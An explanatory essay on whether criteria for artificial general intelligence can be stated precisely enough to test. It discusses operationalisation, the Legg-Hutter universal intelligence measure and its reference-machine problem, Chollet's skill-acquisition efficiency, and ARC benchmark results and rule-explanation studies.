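# Can Criteria for Artificial General Intelligence Be Stated Precisely Enough to Test?

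## What makes a criterion for general intelligence testable?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means artificial intelligence whose abilities are roughly as broad as a human's. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one kind of task, such as translating, predicting protein structures or playing a board game, and cannot apply what it has learned to anything else. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the 2026 paper, coined the term again in 2001, unaware of Gubrud's paper. People still dispute how broad a machine's abilities must be to qualify, and what it would have to do to demonstrate them. *Artificial general intelligence*, an overview from the engineers' professional association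 IEEE, notes that there is no agreed test for whether a given system is AGI.

Those who want to be more definite offer criteria, which are conditions a system must meet to count as generally intelligent. A common criterion is that the system must learn abstractions and tools. Burnell and colleagues, who divide cognition into ten faculties, place concept formation (abstracting the key features of objects, events and ideas into categories) under learning and tool use (using external objects, systems or resources to pursue a goal) under the generation of outputs, so this criterion combines two abilities.

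Another demand is that a system work across environments without retraining, meaning that no one adjusts its weights (the numbers it acquired in training) for each new task. IEEE's overview describes generality partly as carrying knowledge from one setting to another in this way. A further demand, from *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023), is that a system learn objects, actions and sequences autonomously and "incrementally in real time". *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) had already made this demand in nearly the same words, in a list that also calls for generating abstractions.

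A criterion is testable only if competent judges who follow the same procedure would reach the same verdict on the same system. None of these criteria is testable as worded, though most people would accept them all.

### Vague, ambiguous, underspecified

The criterion "learns in real time" is ambiguous. To an engineer who builds braking systems, "real time" means before a deadline. Others mean that the system learns during use rather than in a separate training phase beforehand. A system that learns overnight from each day's work meets the second definition but misses every deadline shorter than a day. Burnell and colleagues separate response speed from learning by leaving speed out of their ten faculties, partly because it depends on hardware and networks. They also treat learning (acquiring knowledge) and memory (keeping it) as separate faculties. Ambiguity is easy to fix, because a speaker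 only has to say which meaning she intended.

Suppose she declares that she meant learning fast enough to keep up with events. The phrase is still vague because it has borderline cases. A system that absorbs a correction within a second qualifies and one that needs a month does not, but it is unclear whether one that needs ten minutes does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes cases where the question is clear but the means of answering it are incomplete from cases where the question itself is incomplete. A better stopwatch helps if nobody knows how long the system took. It does not help if everyone knows that the system took ten minutes, but the ordinary meaning of "real time" does not settle whether that is short enough. In an experiment cited by the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people disagreed about whether an elevator is a vehicle, another borderline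 case, and were inconsistent in their own answers too. Somebody has to draw a line and defend it as useful, since ordinary usage does not supply one.

A criterion can also be underspecified, meaning that it is clear but leaves out details. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of a man with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto who says he will visit one of his sisters. His meaning is clear, but his listener doesn't know which city he will visit. Similarly, "learns in real time" doesn't specify what the system learns, from how much experience, with whose help, or how long the learning lasts. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) lists learning from limited data and learning without destroying old knowledge as separate problems that any plausible AGI must have solved, and a reader could take "learns in real time" to include either, both or neither.

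In conversation, the setting usually makes clear what a speaker leaves unsaid. The encyclopedia's other example is an order for filet mignon, which gets a customer a cooked steak in a restaurant and a raw one at a butcher's, as the customer intended. But claims about AGI pass from laboratory reports to newspapers to contracts, and readers of each fill in the missing details differently, without noticing.

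It can be hard to tell which defect a criterion has. For example, a model can improve by using information in its current input while its weights stay the same, which researchers call in-context learning. One could call this a second sense of "learn", or say that the word is general enough to cover it because it doesn't specify a mechanism. Testers don't have to settle that question, as long as they state whether such improvement counts.

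### From an everyday idea to a score

Operationalisation replaces a construct, a property that nobody can observe directly, with a procedure and a threshold that yield a verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness gives the example of a mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese, so she divides his weight in kilograms by the square of his height in metres and checks whether the result exceeds 30. Any two people with a scale and a tape measure will get the same answer. But the formula ignores the ratio of fat to muscle, so a weightlifter who is 1.80 metres tall and weighs 100 kilograms scores 30.9 and counts as obese.

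Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a scheme from the social sciences that divides measurement into four levels. The first is the background concept, which covers everything that various people mean by a term. Researchers narrow it to a systematised concept, an explicit definition that ties the idea to things one can observe, names the variables to record and gives the rule for combining them. They then build an instrument from the definition, including the instructions and scoring rules, and apply it to obtain measurements. Finally, they question the measurements and often revise the definition.

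In a hypothetical test of learning in real time, the systematised concept is that during one continuous period of use a system gets better at a skill it lacked at the start, and that it keeps the gain the next day. The variables are its success rates in its first twenty attempts, its last twenty, and twenty more a day later. The instrument is an unpublished game, a program that counts wins, and a rule that the next-day rate must exceed the starting rate by at least 30 percentage points. If the measurements for one named system on one date are 15, 80 and 75 percent, the system passes because its next-day rate is 60 points above its starting rate.

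Laying out the steps separates disputes about the concept, such as whether real-time learning has anything to do with what a system remembers the next day, from disputes about the instrument, as when a critic accepts the definition but objects that the game resembles one in the training data. Wallach and colleagues find that machine-learning researchers often jump straight from the background concept to the instrument, so nobody can tell which kind of dispute they are having. In their example, the makers of the benchmark MATH started from "problem-solving abilities" and those of FrontierMath from AI's possible contributions to mathematical research, but people quote both scores as measures of mathematical reasoning. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, add that the right definition depends on who is asking, because an engineer wants to know whether the answers will be accurate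 in an application, while a cognitive scientist wants to know how the system compares with human thinking.

In *The Measurement Revolution?*, a review for economists, Dell and Rambachan (2026) describe measurement as a function *m* that takes the world in all its detail, *U*, and returns something much simpler, *m*(*U*). Researchers can propose many such functions as measures of the same concept, but these functions keep different features of *U* and may support different conclusions. A language model can now draft a dozen plausible scoring rubrics in minutes, so researchers have plenty of candidate measures but need a reason to prefer one.

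### What a testable criterion has to fix

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three parameters unstated: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. The testing protocol of Burnell and colleagues reveals three more, which are what is being tested, what level of performance is sufficient, and who checks the result. Changing any of the six can change whether a system meets the criterion "learns in real time".

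| Parameter | A lenient choice | A strict choice |
|---|---|---|
| System under test | The model with its notes file and other software | The model alone |
| Tasks | Games the developer picks | Unpublished games that an outsider fixed in advance |
| Help and resources | Hints, web search, unlimited attempts | Twenty attempts and no outside help |
| Reference class | The median adult | Expert players |
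| Threshold | Learns as fast as the reference class | Learns twice as fast |
| Judge | The developer | An independent auditor |

The system under test is hard to define. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, because its parts are increasingly hard to separate and users learn little about the product from results for a bare model. They acknowledge that the intelligence testers credit to a model then depends on its harness, the software that feeds it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The choice can determine whether a system passes a test of real-time learning, because writing a useful note counts as learning if the notes file is part of the system, but as outside help if it is not.

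Help also distorts results in other ways. A system that can search the internet will do well on a test of memory for historical facts without remembering any. Burnell and colleagues want testers to consider tool use separately for each test and, at a minimum, to give human participants the same tools as the machines.

Burnell and colleagues propose comparing systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. Aguilera Briones points out that the median adult, the well-educated adult, the domain expert and the whole human population all set different standards, and that a standard need not be human. A criterion with an absolute threshold needs no reference class. Burnell and colleagues express results as the share of the sample that a system outperforms. Beating the median on all ten faculties means matching at least half the sample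 on each, and reaching the 99th percentile means matching almost anyone in it. They hesitate to require a score above the sample's best because the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. Lower thresholds are also subject to uncertainty, since the same system can give wildly different results when it repeats a task. A threshold therefore needs a number of runs and a margin of error, because otherwise two honest judges can follow the same procedure and disagree.

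Aguilera Briones wants the range of domains settled before anyone sees how the system performs, because a claimant who picks the tasks afterwards can choose ones that produce the desired verdict. The choice of judge raises a similar worry. A developer with a stake in the outcome may still reach the right verdict, but a standard that an interested party both writes and certifies is a poor public standard, much like a safety rule written by the firm it regulates. Burnell and colleagues want an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results.

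### Precision and faithfulness

Suppose someone fixes all six and defines AGI as any system that learns twenty unfamiliar games in an afternoon as well as the median adult does. No experiment could show this definition to be false, because it is a decision about how to use a word and contains no prediction that could fail. An experiment could still give us good reason to think the definition is a poor one, for example if a system passed but could not book a train ticket.

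A usable definition of general intelligence gives competent judges conditions under which they can determine whether a system satisfies it. Failure must be possible, since "a definition that cannot be failed cannot be passed," as Aguilera Briones puts it. Rival definitions can each meet this standard and still give conflicting verdicts. Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to assess, under six positions, the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. A similar claim resurfaced in September 2026. The claim held under the definition based on task performance, but not under those based on levels of capability, psychometric profiles or efficiency in acquiring skills. The economic definition gave no answer because there was too little data on whether AI was replacing workers, and the sixth position rejects yes-or-no verdicts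 altogether. One person did all the scoring, and whether other raters would agree is untested, which matters because the study is about whether judges can agree. Even without the scoring, it is plausible that the definitions would give different results, since they measure different things.

A criterion can be precise enough to test and still measure the wrong thing. For example, a test of real-time learning might require a system to reach 90 percent success on one particular puzzle within twenty attempts, at two seconds or less per attempt. Judges would always agree on the result, but a program that stores the solution and reveals it gradually would pass without learning anything. "Picks things up as it goes along, the way a child does" is much closer to what people had in mind, but it is too vague to determine whether a system passes.

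Explication is the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's term for deliberately replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he wanted the replacement to be exact, similar to the original, fruitful in further theorising and, other things equal, simple. Carnap was willing to give up some similarity, as biologists did when they stopped counting whales as fish, against ordinary usage, because the new classification served research better. Peter Strawson objected that to replace the concept is "to change the subject". Carnap answered that many of the old problems came from the looseness of ordinary language, so it did no harm to lose them.

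One could also remove the tension by treating the concept as identical to the test. The physicist Percy Bridgman came close to this in 1927. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he held that length measured with a ruler and length inferred from the travel time of light are strictly two concepts, which may share a name only because the two methods agree wherever both apply. Philosophers and psychologists now mostly regard the doctrine as extreme. Applied to AGI, it would mean that each benchmark defines its own kind of intelligence, so no one could object that a benchmark fails to measure intelligence. Bridgman's condition for sharing a name is still useful, though. If two tests are both meant to measure real-time learning, they should agree about the systems that can take both.

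A test of general intelligence should not aim to be completely faithful to the concept. Dell and Rambachan recall Borges's story of a map as large as the empire it depicted, which was useless as a map. Every test leaves something out, and the tester needs a justification for what is omitted. Thermometers, for example, leave out how cold things feel. A metal railing feels colder than the wooden bench beside it, but a thermometer gives the same reading for both. People accept the reading because temperature, measured this way, has a place in a large body of physical law. Criteria for AGI do not yet have comparable support. Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties and acknowledge that researchers have yet to show how scores on them relate to real-world performance. Until that is shown, the choice of what to leave out depends heavily on how the result will be used. A regulator who wants early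 warning can tolerate false alarms that would ruin a contract, and may reasonably choose a different precise definition of "learns in real time" than a lawyer would.

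## Do mathematical definitions of intelligence give a usable test?

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed a definition that scores an agent on every situation a computer could simulate, so they didn't have to justify leaving any out. They surveyed definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned this sentence into an equation.

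In their set-up, each time an agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins each round, and the agent wins a dollar if it has correctly guessed the number of heads. Always guessing one head wins half the time if the coins are fair, but an agent that notices a bias can do better. With a little effort one can describe almost any task this way, including chess.

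The universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment. The sign Σ means that we add up the results for every environment that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in μ, a number between 0 and 1.
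- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment in bits, and 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight it receives. Each additional bit halves the weight.

*K* stands for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A long string of coin flips almost always has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string can print it.

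There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because they think intelligent agents follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits these numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the weights.

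The equation ranks some familiar cases sensibly. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue can do nothing else. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, scores highest. It weighs every computable explanation of what it has seen and picks the action with the best expected outcome.

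Nobody can compute the score, however. If a tester finds a 40-bit program for an environment, she knows that *K* is at most 40. To show that it is exactly 40, she would have to rule out every shorter program, but some of those run for a very long time without producing anything, and there is no general way to determine whether they will ever finish. She can keep improving her estimates without ever knowing how close they are to the true values.

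### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in, so *K* is defined only relative to a reference machine, a particular universal computer that runs the programs. Legg and Veness point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that a machine resembling the programming language Lisp would favour environments built from lists, while one resembling Prolog would favour environments with logical rules.

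Switching from one universal machine to another changes *K* by no more than the length of the fixed program that lets one imitate the other, whatever is being measured. But because *K* appears in an exponent here, even a few bits matter a great deal.

Suppose there are only two environments. Agent A earns 1 in the first and 0 in the second, and agent B does the reverse. If *K* is 2 for the first environment and 5 for the second, A scores 2⁻² = 0.25 and B scores 2⁻⁵, or about 0.03. On another machine, *K* could be 5 for the first and 2 for the second, which would swap the two scores even though the agents are the same and each complexity has changed by only three bits.

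Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the general case is much worse. They describe an environment in which one first action brings the maximum reward forever and the other brings nothing forever. They give this environment 99.9 percent of the total weight and share out the rest so that every computable environment keeps some weight, which is all that the theory requires. An agent that starts with the rewarded action scores above 0.999 and any other agent scores below 0.001, regardless of what they do afterwards. A suitable choice of weights can put AIXI near the bottom, or put any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, as close to the top as one likes. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

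Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but excluding them requires a definition of a natural machine, which no one has managed to give. Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily other machines can imitate them, but found that the probability distribution he needed does not exist. Another idea is to accept only machines that can imitate some standard machine, and be imitated by it, using short programs. Someone would still have to choose the standard machine, and the rule may not exclude much, since by Leike and Hutter's bound a machine rigged with a margin of 0.001 needs only about ten extra bits to imitate an unrigged one. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) adds that any class of machines with desirable properties for prediction would have to forbid arbitrary weights.

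Legg and Hutter had conceded in 2007 that changing the reference machine can change the ranking of agents. They expected the effect to be small for highly capable agents and simple machines. That may still be true, but it is now a conjecture about particular machines that no theorem supports.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems imply

Giving all problems equal weight does not solve the trouble with weights, because the test could then not distinguish between algorithms. The no-free-lunch theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready show that any two algorithms perform equally well on average when every possible problem counts equally.

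Suppose a learner sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of zeros and ones and has to predict the third. There are eight such strings, and each two-digit beginning is followed by 0 in one of them and by 1 in another. If all eight count equally, every method of prediction is right exactly half the time. A method can do better only if some strings are more common than others and the method favours those.

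Bruce Edmonds took the theorems to show that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter answer that the theorems assume equal weights, which their definition doesn't use. This seems to me to refute the objection as stated.

The same answer works outside the theory, because the problems people face are not a uniform sample of all possible problems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem* (2023) notes that almost all long strings have no pattern that a program could exploit, but that such strings are very rare in practice. It also notes that a preference for simple answers is enough to learn from data with simple structure.

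The theorems imply that an ability is general only relative to some distribution of tasks, so anyone who claims general ability for a system has to name that distribution. Leike and Hutter's results indicate that the distribution can't be chosen on mathematical grounds alone. The theorems don't rule out artificial general intelligence, or one system beating another at every task anyone cares about.

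### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, chooses the tasks that matter to humans. He argues that human intelligence is itself specialised, much as a fit person can run, swim and climb but would not survive on Venus. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points, but they do worse than a simple rule of thumb at finding the longest route. Chollet concludes that a single absolute scale of intelligence is a mistake. This conclusion goes further than the no-free-lunch theorems, which rule out only weighting all tasks equally.

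He also separates intelligence from skill. A developer can buy skill at any known task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. Legg and Hutter accept the consequence that a gigantic look-up table of correct actions would count as highly intelligent, since they care only about performance, and *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) likewise observes that their weighting takes no account of the agent's computation. For Chollet, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. On each task, a system earns

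value × skill threshold × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

averaged over the courses of training that bring it up to the threshold, with failures counting as zero. Its intelligence is the average over all tasks in the scope.

| Term | Meaning | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and value | Which tasks count, and how much | Somebody's choice |
| Skill threshold | How well the system must do to count as having solved the task | Somebody's choice |
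| Priors | The share of the shortest adequate solution that the system contains before training | Lengths of shortest programs |
| Experience | The relevant new information that the system receives in training, relative to the length of that solution | Lengths of shortest programs |
| Generalisation difficulty | The share of the solution still missing, given the initial system and the simplest program that handles the training cases | Lengths of shortest programs |

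Suppose the shortest program that solves a task is 100 bits long. A system starts with 20 of those bits and receives 30 in training, leaving 50 missing. Its priors are 0.2, its experience is 0.3 and the generalisation difficulty is 0.5, so its ratio is 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. A slower learner starts with the same 20 bits but has to meet the same facts several times before it learns them, and Chollet counts them as new each time. If its experience adds up to 0.8, its ratio is 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. The look-up table scores almost zero because its priors already contain the solution, so no difficulty remains.

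Nobody can measure priors, experience or generalisation difficulty exactly, because all three depend on Kolmogorov complexity, which depends on the choice of reference machine. Even rough estimates are hard to get for a large language model. A developer with a complete list of the training data may still be unable to say how many bits of a puzzle's solution the model took from that data.

A tester can control these quantities without measuring them. Chollet recommends tasks that the developers have not seen and that assume only a short, explicit list of prior knowledge: objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and basic geometry. His benchmark, ARC, follows this advice. But *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) points out that people designed most of its puzzles by hand and calibrated their difficulty on human performance, so the formalism "plays no operative role in the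 test".

Chollet intends his formula to be useful for research and does not present it as the one true definition of intelligence. A sympathetic dialogue, *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), questions whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence.

### Computable versions

Legg and Hutter suggested replacing *K* with a measure that also counts running time. Leonid Levin's *Kt* adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. This makes *Kt* computable, because a tester can abandon any program once it has run so long that its total must exceed the lowest found so far. In 1998 Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado used *Kt* to grade the difficulty of letter series such as "a, d, g, j" in a test called the C-test. Legg and Hutter criticized the C-test mainly because its subjects only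 predict and never act.

*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) proposed an interactive test, the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test. A tester can stop it at any moment, and the estimate improves the longer it runs. According to *AI Evaluation* (2014), the test's designers hoped it would work for humans, other animals, machines and groups, need no knowledge of the subject, favour no species or culture, and run without human intervention. Ordinary IQ tests could not meet these aims. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) recounts that in 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote simple programs that scored about as well as people on IQ tests.

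Hernández-Orallo and Dowe could not use every environment, so they chose a class that separates good agents from bad ones, leaving out random environments and those in which an agent can die. The first prototype was simpler still. According to Legg and Veness, its environments had three, six or nine states with random connections, its rewards followed a fixed random path, and it used the file-compression program gzip in place of *K*. People did no better than Q-learning, a basic algorithm that records how much reward each action has brought in each state. Legg and Veness suspect that random patterns suit algorithms better than people. Although the prototype's scores were precise enough for anyone to check, *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) concludes, with good reason, that the prototype "does not measure intelligence properly".

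Legg and Veness stay closer to the original equation. They generate environments from programs whose bits are chosen at random, so each extra bit halves a program's chance of being sampled. This builds the equation's weights into the sampling, so nobody has to calculate *K*. An agent's Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) is its average reward over the sampled programs.

Shane Legg and Joel Veness had to make many choices by hand to build the test in "An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure" (2011). Their reference machine was BF, a programming language with eight one-character commands, to which they added a ninth that writes a random symbol. They discarded programs that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a cycle, scaled rewards to lie between −100 and +100, and fixed the number of cycles an agent spends in each environment.

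In trials of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked in the order Legg and Veness expected, from a random agent, which scored zero, up to MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI. In shorter trials MC-AIXI no longer ranked first, apparently because it learns slowly, so the length of the trial affects which agent counts as more intelligent. The results were qualitatively the same with 2, 5, 10 or 20 symbols, and with the order of reward and observation reversed. This is some evidence that the ranking does not depend on small details of the machine, but every variant used the same language, and Legg and Veness call it a single data point. They also judged the test by whether it agreed with their own view of which agents were smarter, which would be harder to do with agents whose order is in dispute.

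Hernández-Orallo's new version of the C-test, from October 2026, uses a language model as the reference machine. A rule written in ordinary words counts as short if the model assigns those words a high probability, and running time is the number of tokens (word fragments) the model needs to apply the rule. "The weekdays backwards, interleaved with the months" has a short description under this measure, whereas a description for a bare machine would have to spell out every name. Twelve models took the 51 items that Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, had certified. They did worse as the calculated complexity rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The method can therefore grade questions by difficulty before any system has solved them, which most benchmarks cannot do.

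The choice of reference machine still matters. With Qwen3-14B as the reference, Claude Haiku 4.5's fitted success rate fell to one third at 105 bits and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's at 94. With Microsoft's Phi-4, the figures were 97 and 125, which reverses their order, as with agents A and B. The reversal may be partly chance, since Phi-4 certified only 38 items, a different set from Qwen3-14B's. The test also consists entirely of English sequences, mostly from Western culture, as Hernández-Orallo acknowledges.

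*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) takes a more drastic approach and replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks, each with a weight that somebody chooses. Anyone can compute the result, but it is an ordinary weighted benchmark, so people can argue about the list and the weights.

### The ideal as a guide

Legg and Hutter offered their equation as a definition of intelligence, not a test. They compare it to the definition of a random sequence as one with no regularity that a program could exploit. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so people run a set of statistical tests instead. If passing those tests defined randomness, a sequence constructed to pass them would count as random even if it had an obvious pattern. They think it is better to define the ideal cleanly and keep improving the tests.

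The comparison with randomness is a good reason not to reject a definition merely because nobody can compute it. It is also a reason to draw fresh test environments from a wide range, since an agent can memorise a fixed list. But the choice of reference machine matters more for intelligence than for randomness. Changing the machine shifts the complexity of a sequence by at most a constant, which makes no difference to whether an infinite sequence is random. Changing the machine can, however, change which of two agents counts as more intelligent, so testers of universal intelligence have to choose which version of the definition to approximate.

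The Legg-Hutter score also has no threshold for AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) takes the score as inspiration and treats intelligence as a continuum on which the threshold for AGI need not be defined very precisely. That is reasonable for comparing agents' capabilities, but deciding whether a particular system is AGI requires a threshold.

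## How could one test whether a system learns abstractions and tools?

The criterion that a system must learn abstractions and tools is narrower than Legg and Hutter's score, which covers every ability at once. An abstraction is something that different cases have in common. For example, a cow in a barn and a dot in a circle are both cases of one thing being inside another. A tester has to make several decisions before using this criterion.

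A tester has to decide whether an abstraction is something inside the system or a pattern in its behaviour. On the first view, to have learned the abstraction of containment, for example, a system needs an internal state that recurs whenever one thing contains another. On the second, it only has to handle many different cases of containment correctly.

The tester also has to decide whether the abstraction must be new to the system. A language model has read about barns, boxes and set theory, so it doesn't need to learn containment from a puzzle. A strict tester would require an abstraction the system lacked beforehand, but she can rarely check this without the training data.

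Finally, "learns tools" could mean learning to use a supplied calculator, or writing one when none is available. Burnell and colleagues' definition of tool use requires only the first.

### A grid puzzle

Chollet's benchmark ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, tests for abstractions by behaviour. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, usually about three. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then receives a new grid and has to produce its partner, with every cell correct. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people need about 30 seconds per puzzle on average.

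*BDH-CQ* (2026) describes a simple one, in which the output marks the cells that are filled in both of two panels. A puzzle with this rule could look like this, with X for a filled cell and O for a marked one:

```
             Left     Right    Output

Example 1    X . .    . X .    . . .
             . X .    X X X    . O .
             X . .    . . .    . . .

Example 2    X X .    . X .    . O .
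             . . X    X X X    . . O
             X X .    . X .    . O .

Test         X . X    X . X      ?
             . X .    X . X
             X . X    . X .
```

After the first example, the rule could be "mark the centre" or "mark the cells filled in both panels". The second example rules out "mark the centre", because the centre stays empty there. In the test, the panels share only their top corners, so the answer is a grid with those two corners marked. The puzzle comes with no description of overlap, so the solver has to abstract it from the examples.

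But a correct answer doesn't prove that the solver did so. Language models usually receive the grids as numbers, one for each colour. If filled cells are 1s and marked cells are 2s, a solver can add the panels together, keep the 2s and delete the rest. This works here but fails if the colours change.

### Scores and the brute-force objection

The scores below come from Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, and from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark.

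| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Icecuber, from the first competition | 17% | 1.6% |
| Late 2024 | ARChitects, from the 2024 competition | 56% | 2.5% |
| December 2024 | Preview of OpenAI's o3 | 76–88% | not given |
| May 2025 | Released o3, medium effort | 53% | 3% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | not given | 37.6% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

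Between 2020 and early 2024, developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, but the best score on ARC-AGI-1 reached only about 34 percent. Scores rose when systems began to adapt to each puzzle while working on it, by searching for a rule or training further on its examples.

ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format but combines several rules in one puzzle, or uses symbols whose meaning the solver must work out. Chollet and colleagues tested candidate puzzles on 407 people and kept only those that at least two solved. Across all attempts, people got 66 percent of the test grids right. Both benchmarks are now close to saturation, since the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all score 98.5 percent on the first and over 93 percent on the second.

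The o3 preview reached 88 percent at an estimated cost of $20,000 per puzzle. The 2025 Science News article *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reported the objection that a model with enough computing power could generate all possible answers and select the one that fits best. The article gave a lower cost of about $3,000 per puzzle, which is still a lot for a task that takes a person half a minute.

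The objection fails if it means that a computer could simply try every possible answer. A three-by-three grid with ten colours has a billion possible fillings, and the solver has no answer key to compare them with. It can only check whether a rule reproduces the examples. A computer can, however, search through a huge number of candidate rules, and most of the successful entries in 2020 did that. The best single entry solved only 20 percent of the private puzzles, but all the entries together solved 49 percent. Chollet and colleagues concluded that nearly half the puzzles might reward computing power rather than efficient abstraction. So brute force could have solved many of the puzzles, although this does not show that o3 used it.

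Listing thousands of rules explains later results poorly. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning, too few to list that many rules. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $2.20 per puzzle on the harder benchmark, according to ARC Prize (2025).

The 2026 report gives a better reason for doubt. While solving a puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and 6 magenta. These are ARC's colour codes, but the prompt had not mentioned ARC or colours. The model had evidently been trained on a lot of ARC data. Chollet and colleagues think such training helps models solve the private puzzles too, because they resemble the public ones, but cannot tell how much it helps. A high score therefore doesn't show whether a model forms new abstractions or recognises ones it already has.

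### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute has tried to find out which rules the models use. Their 2023 benchmark, ConceptARC, has puzzles for 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". The group made the puzzles easy for people and varied how they present each concept, so a solver who has grasped a concept should solve all of its puzzles. According to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), humans scored 91 percent, the best program from the ARC competition 52 percent and GPT-4 25 percent.

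Two years later, the models had caught up. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave the 480 test items to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and asked for both the output grid and the rule in words. People then sorted the rules by whether they captured the intended abstraction, fitted the examples in an unintended way, or did not fit the examples.

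In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. A human participant stated this rule. Gemini proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by colour number, and deleting the first two, which fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle, but Claude chose the second-smallest number among the rarest ones. This happened to give the right answer, so anyone who scored only the output grid would have credited Claude with the concept of a middle.

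With text input and medium effort, o3 got 77 percent of the grids right, compared with 73 percent for humans on their first attempt. When o3 could also run Python programs, its accuracy was about the same, but it gave an unintended or incorrect rule for about 27 percent of the grids it got right. That share was also about 27 percent for Gemini, 19 percent for Claude and 7 percent for humans.

When the models received pictures instead of numbers, accuracy understated how often they found the intended rule. With Python, o3 gave the intended rule for 40 percent of the items but the correct grid for only 29 percent. Gemini's figures were 23.5 and 5.8 percent. The models often found the rule but applied it incorrectly, for example by getting the size of the grid wrong.

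The comparison with humans is uncertain. The human participants saw pictures, and nobody has tested whether people given rows of numbers would also look for patterns in the numbers. For about 19 percent of the correct human grids, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. A model's stated rule may also differ from the one it followed, although Beger and colleagues found that the grid matched the stated rule in over 90 percent of the cases they checked.

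Asking for the rule also makes the verdict depend on human judgement. Four annotators independently classified 192 rules, and any two of them agreed on 85 percent on average. The models were less consistent. When Beger and colleagues gave them 48 items three times, a model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55 percent of cases. A tester can report a stable average from such data, but she can't say with much confidence whether a model has a particular abstraction.

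### Many uses of one rule

A program can judge whether a solver has learned a rule if the test asks the solver to use that rule in several ways. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) sets five exercises on each of 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The model must write a program for the rule, tell valid examples from invalid ones, invent a new example, repair a broken one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, produced the correct grid for 63 to 89 percent of the puzzles but passed all five exercises for only 21 to 58 percent. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five for 1 to 8 percent.

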